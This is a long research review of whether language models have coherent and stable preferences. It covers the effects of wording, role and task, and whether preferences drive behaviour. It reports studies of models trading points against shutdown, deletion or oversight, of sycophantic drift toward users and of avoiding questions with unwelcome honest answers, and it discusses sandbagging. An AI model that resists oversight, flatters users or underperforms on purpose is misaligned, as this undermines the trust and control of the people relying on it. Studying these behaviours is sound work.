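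If researchers can measure incoherence automatically, developers can also train against it. *Revealed Rationality* proposes generating many artificial budget problems, having a model solve them, and penalising it by 1 minus its efficiency index. The buyer in the earlier example would receive a penalty of 2/7. The paper suggests keeping the model in one role within each batch, because a grocery shopper and a pension adviser need not share preferences, and describing the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions between wordings. Ajayi and colleagues similarly hope that ladder scores could serve as a training reward.

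Both proposals have a loophole. A model could avoid the budget penalty by always spending half its money on each good, and it could pass every ladder test by always choosing the fixed alternative, which makes every curve flat. A developer would need other training signals to keep the answers sensible. *Revealed Rationality* presents its penalty as an addition to existing methods.

Developers can also train a model towards a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from a portfolio's expected return. They trained it towards two targets, one almost indifferent to risk and one much more cautious, and report that its choices closely matched each target. An investor with either target would be coherent, so a developer could not use a penalty for incoherence to choose between them.

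## Whether preferences survive changes of wording, order and context

A model's preferences are stable if it makes the same choices after a change that leaves the options the same. Stability is a separate property from transitivity. Suppose a model helps people decide which of three projects to fund, and its choices always follow one of these rankings:

| What the model is writing | First | Second | Third |
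|---|---|---|---|
| A news article | Flood relief | Vaccines | Library |
| A Reddit post | Library | Flood relief | Vaccines |

Neither ranking contains a cycle, but the library is last in one context and first in the other. A researcher who pooled the answers from both contexts would see the model pick the library half the time against either rival. The model would look indifferent, although it has a firm preference in each context.

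Such a model can lose money just as an agent with cyclic preferences can, if a trader controls the context. It would pay a dollar to swap the library for flood relief while writing the article, and another dollar to swap back while writing the post.

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka calls preferences strong if they "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak preferences are tendencies that appear when averaged over many trials but flip when conditions change. In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham quotes this distinction and concludes that utility functions are a poor way to think about language models, partly because their answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. This variation is a weak reason to reject utility functions, since a Thurstonian utility model already allows for randomness. Flips between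 contexts are a bigger problem, because repeated trials within one context would not reveal them.

### Order, labels and answer scales

The simplest test swaps the order of two options and counts how often the model still picks the same one. The results vary a lot between studies. When Kerche and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare countries, cities and neighbourhoods, it gave the same answer in both orders 97% of the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports about 80% for five other models on similar questions about countries. In the moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues, the answer usually changed when the order was swapped.

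*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Changing the option labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" barely affected most models' choices at the anchor time horizons. At other horizons, both the labels and the order of the options affected the choices of several model families.

Position bias also depends on the question's wording. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), models seemed to favour the first option more when the prompt was phrased as a command, and sometimes favoured the second when it contained a parenthesis. A prompt that led models to favour the first of two names was likely to do the same for cities. So a researcher can't measure a model's position bias under one wording and subtract it from answers to another.

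Survey scales have a similar problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four possible answers. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. So for these older models, a survey's layout could affect the answers more than the typical difference between countries.

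### Paraphrases and response formats

Larger models are generally less sensitive to paraphrasing, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites a test on World Values Survey questions in which paraphrasing still affected every model. Choices between pairs seem more robust than questionnaire answers. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted stayed coherent when they translated the prompts into seven languages, changed the phrasing and labels, or added unrelated text.

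*LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as which of two countries has better vibes or is more democratic, then tested whether various changes to the prompt or settings shifted its choices. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) had one in 8 of 150. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.5 and 7.5 significant results, so there is little sign that either change mattered.

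The format of the response may matter more. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a LessWrong post, tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on choices between 12 tasks, such as writing a poem or planning to sabotage nuclear plants. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. A Bradley–Terry fit rated each task relative to doing nothing. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but the sizes sometimes differed substantially, partly because the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when answering in free text.

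A preference for a harmless task over a harmful one looks strong in this test by Paleka's definition, but the distances between tasks do not. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) also reports highly consistent preferences in five frontier models across two measurement methods.

### Permission to be neutral

Khan and colleagues showed that a neutral option can change whether GPT-4o appears to value lives differently by nationality. They had the model compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that answer.

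They conclude that the forced-choice hierarchy is largely a product of the method. But the neutral answer could be a product of training, since developers train models not to rank people by nationality. If someone deployed the model to allocate medicine and it could not abstain, its forced choices might better predict what it would do. If it could abstain or split the medicine equally, the forced choices would exaggerate its bias.

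Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers in 24 models. They used 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and protection, and ranked them for each model in two ways:

- For stated preferences, they named two values and asked which should take priority.
- For revealed preferences, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions. Another model had labelled each action with the values it supports. A choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

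They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Neutral answers did not count towards either ranking.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
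| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could answer neutrally in comparisons between two stated values, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced-choice ranking of stated values therefore depends heavily on comparisons where models would give a neutral answer if allowed.

Mahajan and colleagues think that excluding neutral answers removes weak preferences and leaves the strong ones, which better predict choices in the dilemmas. Comparing every pair of sixteen values in both orders and five wordings gives 1,200 answers per model. If 95% are neutral, only 60 remain, or seven or eight comparisons per value. Discarding that many answers at random would make the ranking noisier and lower its correlation with choices in the dilemmas, but the correlation rose, which supports their explanation. However,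 the forced-choice baseline reproduces an earlier protocol, and if its questions were worded differently from those that allowed neutral answers, the wording could explain part of the rise.

Some models rarely picked an action once they could also be neutral in the dilemmas. Variants of one 8-billion-parameter Mistral model were neutral in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal about 70% of the time. A ranking built from the few remaining choices is mostly noise, and two unrelated rankings of 16 items will often have a correlation as low as −0.25 by chance. So the low correlations in the third row don't show that these models act against their stated values.

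The team also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and told it always to choose the action backed by the higher-ranked value. A few small models matched their stated ranking slightly better, but many, including all the Claude models, matched it less well. This is weak evidence about preferences, because a model could follow the instruction and still disagree with the labels about which values each action supports.

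### Roles and personas

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, gave the game to ten open-weight models. A model either advised "Player A", took the role of Player A in a story told in the third person, or played directly against "me". The game and the payoffs were the same each time. Their regression estimates imply these average offers, as shares of the pot:

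| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, third person | Playing, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 43.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference, so the models were consistent within each framing. But some went from giving almost nothing to giving almost half when their role was different, while OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 hardly changed how much they gave.

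Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs have the same structure, but both Llama 4 models now offered no discount. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers suggest that the disguise works partly because the models no longer recall the academic literature on the game, which shows that people often share.

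Personas had less effect. The researchers told models to think like one of 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job and home town. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models in this test.

More extreme personas can change preferences completely. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two tasks they would complete and fitted utilities to the choices. When they prompted Gemma 3 27B to adopt an evil persona, its utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. The two sets of preferences were therefore nearly unrelated, and far from exact opposites.

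Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the default assistant's utilities from the model's internal activations. The same probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.243, so it had picked up something more general than the assistant's preferences. When the researchers strengthened the probe's direction in the activations for one task and weakened it for the other, they could switch the choices of every persona they tried. The personas seem to share some of the internal processes that produce choices, but the researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying them all.

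Training can leave tendencies that a prompt does not remove. *More Than Just Style* (2026) took models trained towards one personality type, such as "Feeling", and prompted them to show the opposite, such as "Thinking". The trained tendency still influenced the choices in 73.9% of 138 comparisons and reversed in the rest.

### The task the model is doing

A model in ordinary use has a task even when nobody gives it a persona. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* compares the choices models make when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and when given no stated task. The models reasoned briefly within the task before choosing. To exclude position effects, the researchers tested only the country choices that stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed.

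Switching from one task to another significantly changed the choices between countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with significant changes in 33 of 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. More capable models are apparently not more stable here, perhaps because they adapt their answers more to the task.

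The researchers also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including money, deaths averted and events that affect AI systems. The broad order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

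Exchange rates, the ratios between outcomes' utilities, were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of five estimates from different tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, though sampling error alone would push this figure above 1. Two tasks differed on average by a factor of about 1.55. The ratios also become erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero. Even so, the result is a good reason not to quote one exchange rate as a fixed property of a model.

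All five models ranked rich countries relatively higher when asked a bare question, with no stated task, than they did on average across the tasks. A bare question is therefore not a neutral baseline, and earlier studies that used bare questions measured preferences in one context among many.

### Earlier conversation

Arguing with a model can also change its answers. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations in which simulated users argued with ten models over five turns. Only 31.5% ended with the same verdict as in the first turn. Models typically started balanced and moved towards the user's side, whichever side that was. These were opinions about contested claims, which a good argument can reasonably change, but good arguments can't explain every shift when the shifts went in opposite directions.

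*Model vs. User* (2026) found that models expressed a value strongly in their first response and more mildly later, even when nobody had argued against it or steered them towards a milder view. Preference research usually asks a single question in a fresh conversation, so it may record values when models express them most strongly.

Some conversations change models' values very little. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people fixed values and let them talk to each other. By the stricter of two measures, the values drifted in 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by the small model Gemma 4 E4B. A persona description may help keep values stable, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

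### Reasoning before answering

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. In the dictator game, asking for a rationale moved the average offer by at most 6.4 percentage points. Ajayi and colleagues instead switched models' trained reasoning on and off in their value ladders, and found that reasoning helped some models and hurt another.

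### Points against penalties

Stable preferences should also respond sensibly when the stakes rise. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told each model to maximise its points, but said that picking 3 would bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The penalties and rewards were hypothetical. They asked each question 50 times at every level.

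Severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. The researchers classed only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, in which the model either changed its choices gradually or switched cleanly at some level of severity. They classed 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off. They called the pattern of change unstable in 22 of the 48.

These labels make the models look less coherent than they may be. In 14 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, the model's choices never varied, and a model that always takes the points has a stable preference and is following its instructions. The test for instability is also very strict, because a model fails it with a single reversal between neighbouring levels. Suppose a model's chance of picking 3 falls in equal steps from 90% at level 0 to 10% at level 10. With 50 answers per level, sampling error would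 create at least one reversal more than 80% of the time, and the researchers would then label the model unstable.

Their second experiment tests stability more directly. They told the models that this was the final round, which should matter only to a model that avoids penalties to score more points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o became much more averse to oversight, and the severity at which it gave up the extra point half the time fell from 7.34 to 3.82. Strategy doesn't easily explain that shift, since oversight matters less, if anything, when no rounds remain. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because there were only ten answers per level.

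### When a change of answer is reasonable

A common reply to these findings is that people's choices also change with wording and context. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews experiments in which people's choices in games like the dictator game depended on the words describing the actions, even when the payoffs were identical. Cook and colleagues note that people also share less when the other player seems more distant, as in the currency trade.

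The reply has some force. If a model's preferences shift about as much as a person's, it would be odd to conclude from that alone that the model has no preferences. But the reply doesn't support a model's claim to be rational, because psychologists count many framing effects as failures of rationality in people too.

A better defence is that some of these changes alter the options. Gustafsson's rule from the money-pump debate helps identify which changes do this, since it treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Two players who must divide a pot may each have some claim to it, whereas a trader owes a buyer no share of a currency position. An adviser may reasonably recommend what best serves the client and still be generous when playing the game themselves. A model that writes a Reddit post for someone may be predicting what that person wants to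 publish, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* does not separate such predictions from changes in the model's own preferences.

By the same rule, a model's choice should not depend on the order of two options, their labels or the direction of an answer scale, because none of these gives a reason to choose differently. It is also hard to see why Mistral Small 3.1 offers 44% of the pot when it is called Player A in a story and 16% when it plays in the first person.

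The rule also does not justify a plain mistake about the evidence. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. Choosing the larger number does not show which currency someone prefers. Yet the models then favoured options in the chosen currency almost as strongly as when people did prefer it. Every ChatGPT-4o explanation that the researchers reviewed contained the false inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

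## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

A language model could rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring any of them about, because its answers to "which would you prefer?" don't affect which outcome occurs. To show that a preference is also a motive, a researcher has to make the preferred outcome depend on what the model does, then show that the model behaves differently on the same task when only the outcome changes. The researcher also has to avoid telling the model to act on its preferences, since it might then just be following instructions.

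In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues took a first step toward testing this by replacing their forced choices with open-ended questions. For example, they asked which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted to the model's forced choices, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They concluded that these models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

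If a question has ten possible answers, naming one at random would match the top-ranked option only 10% of the time, so the ranking clearly carries over to the new format. But the model is still only naming an option, without saving a painting or giving anything up. A model that treats the most famous painting as the best answer would pick it in both tests, whether or not it had any motive to protect the painting.

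### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences affect how they handle ordinary requests. They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities that could receive donations. They asked each model to compare every pair, and separately to rank 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

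In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the models' measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This matters to a user who takes the advice, but it is weak evidence of a motive because "which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "which do you prefer?". The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings.

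The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. Three also gave different reasons for refusing. They called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about the quarter of entities they liked most, compared with 51% to 61% for the quarter they liked least. However, a model may have learned to be careful about controversial organisations, which could cause both the low ranking and the refusals.

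Slama and colleagues then tested whether models perform better for entities they prefer. They gave the models yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred. A third was less accurate for entities it preferred, though this effect met the preregistered threshold for significance on only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no clear relationship.

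For the two models that favoured preferred entities, the correlations between preference and accuracy were 0.55 and 0.64. Tiny differences in accuracy can produce correlations this large here, because each entity's accuracy was averaged over 9,427 questions, which removes most of the noise. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, a gain of about 64 correct answers.

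The researchers also promised donations for success on longer tasks that required tools, such as searching the web or solving hacking challenges. They compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that no effect exists, because the tests were small. The hacking test had 16 tasks and 400 runs for each group of entities, so a gap of about six percentage points could arise by chance, and an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have been undetectable.

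These results matter partly because they bear on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* does not measure sandbagging directly, and the models had little opportunity to plan it because they answered with as little written reasoning as their settings allowed.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

The second half of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is a more controlled test. Zhou and Ackerman had each of their seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts with the same task but different outcomes, one from the top third of that model's own ranking and one from the bottom third.

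Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. They compared 8,400 pairs and found a winner in 3,865. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those pairs, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text.

A result this close to 50% could mean that the models always write equally well, or that the judges can't tell good work from slightly better work. So Zhou and Ackerman ran a positive control, a comparison where they expected a difference. Both prompts now promised the same funding for a children's hospital, and one also urged the model to do its best.

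| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Urged to try hard | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Preferred outcome | Children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

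On the same tasks and with the same judging procedure, responses written under the instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. If preferred outcomes had motivated the models even a fraction as much as the instruction did, the test would probably have detected it. A very small effect is still possible, since the interval extends to a win rate of 53.6%.

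The fourth row addresses the possibility that the models were already doing their best for every outcome. Texts written for preferred outcomes did no better than texts written for the children's hospital, and texts written under the instruction to try hard did much better than the hospital texts.

The promise of a highly ranked outcome, such as saving 1,000 people, did not produce better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. This comparison matters because in three of the four domains even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved a life, so a model might have worked equally hard for preferred and dispreferred outcomes. The win rate also did not rise reliably with the gap between the two outcomes' utilities. The result was still null when the models reasoned before writing essays. On a coding benchmark, they solved 57.7% of problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5% for dispreferred ones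 and 57.3% when no outcome was stated.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. When success would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them. They did not measure the outcomes' utilities, but the models would almost certainly have ranked them at the bottom. So some very strong aversions do seem to affect how well models write, though the cause may be a trained reaction to harmful requests rather than the ranking itself.

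### Choosing a task and then doing it

Preferences seem to affect what a model chooses to do more than how well it does it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a choice in a hypothetical scenario is not a revealed preference, because the chooser faces no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked.

In one experiment, models could choose to do a task a set number of times or twice that number. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, while others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. A simple tendency to save words can't explain this, because it would apply equally to both kinds of task. The difference tended to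 be larger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering.

Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium. It could also be caution, since every extra conversion adds a chance of error, while a metaphor has no single right answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the preference determined how much work the model did.

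In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about six times in seven. An assistant free to choose among requests might therefore skip those where honesty was most useful.

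There is also causal evidence from one model. Gilg and colleagues used the preference direction from their probe to steer Gemma 3 27B between two tasks. The chance that it chose a given task rose from about 1% when they steered most strongly against that task to 99% when they steered most strongly towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method did not work on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, so the result may not generalise.

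If a preference guides action, a model should also still act on it when doing so has a moderate price. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose one theme 55% of the time on average when it was free, and 28% when it cost coins. A model that cared only about coins should have stopped choosing it altogether, but paying coins is a sacrifice only if the model values them.

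### Working backwards from decisions

Researchers can also start with a model's decisions and infer the preferences that would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. They asked four model configurations how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

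Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing the condition: 1 − p
- ruling it out: 4p
- deferring: 0.5

Deferring has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. Below that range the model should rule the condition out, and above it the model should diagnose it. Researchers can therefore work out the ratios between the three penalties from the values of p at which a model's decisions change. Yamin and colleagues estimated these ratios statistically, allowing for random variation in the choices. They also asked each model directly what penalties it would use.

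The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the cheapest option under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted again after adding its own probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

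The fitted costs described the decisions better than the models' own reports did, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers estimated them from those same decisions. In some settings, the models also almost always deferred. Any fitted costs that put the cost of deferring close to zero will match such decisions, so the match is little evidence of how the models weigh false alarms against missed illnesses.

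The more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that the fitted costs changed when the researchers put the model's own earlier probability estimate into the prompt. The models' decisions became more consistent, but they deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost. An agent with fixed preferences would not change them after reading its own estimate. So the fitted costs summarise what a model does under one prompt and may not predict what it does under another.

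Yamin and colleagues tested this prediction by giving the models the true probabilities. They calculated how much the decisions should improve if only the models' beliefs changed and their costs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. When the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75, but they could fit those costs only after seeing the decisions.

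The results were better when the prompt specified the costs. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. The predicted benefit of following the instruction correlated with the actual benefit at 0.56, so the fitted costs helped predict which models would benefit most.

### Why better rewards don't produce better work

The simplest explanation for Zhou and Ackerman's null result is that the measured preferences don't motivate models. A model may have learned which outcomes people consider better and use that knowledge when asked to compare outcomes, but not when writing an essay. This would also explain why larger differences in utility did not reliably affect essay quality.

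But preferences do seem to affect which task a model takes on, what it recommends and whether it helps at all. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in five older models, including GPT-4o. Promising a $1,000 reward for a task made the models more likely to choose it, but prompts meant to motivate them did not reliably improve their work. The models also did better on tasks they had rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. These correlations are across different tasks, however, so a model could simply have given low ratings to tasks it does badly, such as counting to a billion.

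A second explanation is that models already do their best, whatever the reward. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The models averaged 68.6% accuracy when promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment. The researchers argue that a model is always at maximum effort because each query triggers a fixed computation.

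That argument is too strong. The computation for each token may be roughly fixed, but a model that reasons can write more or fewer tokens before answering. The writing experiments also showed that an instruction can improve a model's work. The argument is more plausible for tasks with a single correct answer. A weaker version may also be true, in which training to be helpful sets a usual standard of work that instructions can change but rewards can't. Slama and colleagues suggest that such training may hide the effect of preferences on performance.

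Models may also not believe the promises, since a line in a prompt saying that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins is not very credible. The results for harmful outcomes show that models noticed what the sponsor would fund, but a model could avoid helping with something harmful even if it thought the story was fictional. The prompts also told models to focus solely on the task, which may have encouraged them to ignore the sponsor.

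Researchers could test this third explanation with rewards they can deliver. For several rounds, they could follow good work with the model's preferred task, so that the conversation contains evidence that the promise is real. If the model's work then improved more when it was promised a preferred task than when it was promised a dispreferred one, disbelief would be a likely reason for the earlier null result.

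To test whether models are already writing as well as they can, a researcher could promise a model the outcome it prefers if it loses the competition, since a model that can't write better could still write worse. If it wrote worse more often for outcomes it preferred, its preferences would be motivating its behavior. If its writing didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because helpfulness training might prevent the model from doing bad work on purpose.

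Researchers could use Gilg and colleagues' method for a test that depends less on whether the model believes the sponsor. They could strengthen the preference direction on the words describing the promised outcome, then have judges compare the essays. If this changed which outcome Gemma chose but not how well it wrote, the preference would be guiding its choices without motivating its work.

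## What models say and assume about their own rationality

If a user asks an assistant how it makes choices, it may well answer, "I weigh the options and choose consistently." A model can write that sentence without checking it against any of its choices. The answer could come from human writing about sensible people, from training in how an assistant should describe itself, or from how the user phrased the question. It could also draw on some access the model has to its own processing, and it would be a report in the ordinary sense only if it did.

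### Where the sentence can come from

Models learn from textbooks that define a rational agent as one with transitive preferences, and from a great deal of fiction about logical computers. "I choose consistently" is a likely continuation of both. If models claimed to be consistent only because of human text, a base model completing an interview with an imaginary AI should make the claim about as often as the assistant trained from that base model.

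Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document about their intended character, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It covers what the model is as well as what it should do, and one section acknowledges that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A 2025 version, since replaced, also describes itself as an outline of intended behaviour (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). A developer writes such a document before training the model it describes, so a sentence that the model learns from it can't be a report of how that model turned out.

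Anthropic has traced one habit of self-description to this kind of training. When asked about its experiences, Claude Mythos Preview often gave answers such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". A forum post, *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, quotes the explanation in the model's system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with it. Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to an output, and often traced these answers to data about the model's character, specifically about uncertainty over its consciousness. This is good evidence that training can supply a model's statements about itself, though these statements concern experience rather than rationality. The same method would work on a model's claims to be consistent.

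The wording of a question also affects how models describe themselves. Zhou and colleagues gave models more than one questionnaire about intuition. On one, every model except GPT-4 scored as more inclined to intuitive thinking than people. On another, all but the Qwen models scored as less intuitive than people. The questionnaires have different human comparison groups, which may explain part of the conflict, but it is hard to see either result as a finding about how the models think.

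There is less evidence that models have access to their own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to words. A model with special access to its own probabilities should describe them better than it describes a similar model's. The study found no such advantage.

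It would be hard for a model to judge its own consistency by introspection, because in most experiments it makes each choice in a separate conversation and can't see the others. Even if it knew exactly how it was choosing between A and B, it wouldn't learn from that how it chooses between B and C. To find a cycle, it would have to work out its answers to the other questions and compare them.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

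Kim tried to infer models' opinions of their own rationality from how they play a game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out should guess about 22, and one who expects them to go a step further should guess about 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own guess.

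In October 2025, Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total. In each trial, the model explained its reasoning before giving a number.

Kim classed 21 of the models as telling their opponents apart. Their median guesses were 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. The table gives the medians for some individual models, including three of the seven that Kim did not put in this group.

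| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you | Among the 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

Kim treats a lower guess as a sign that the model rates its opponents as more rational, and concludes that these 21 models rank themselves as most rational, other AIs second and humans last. Kim also calls the ability to tell opponents apart self-awareness, in a functional sense that does not imply consciousness.

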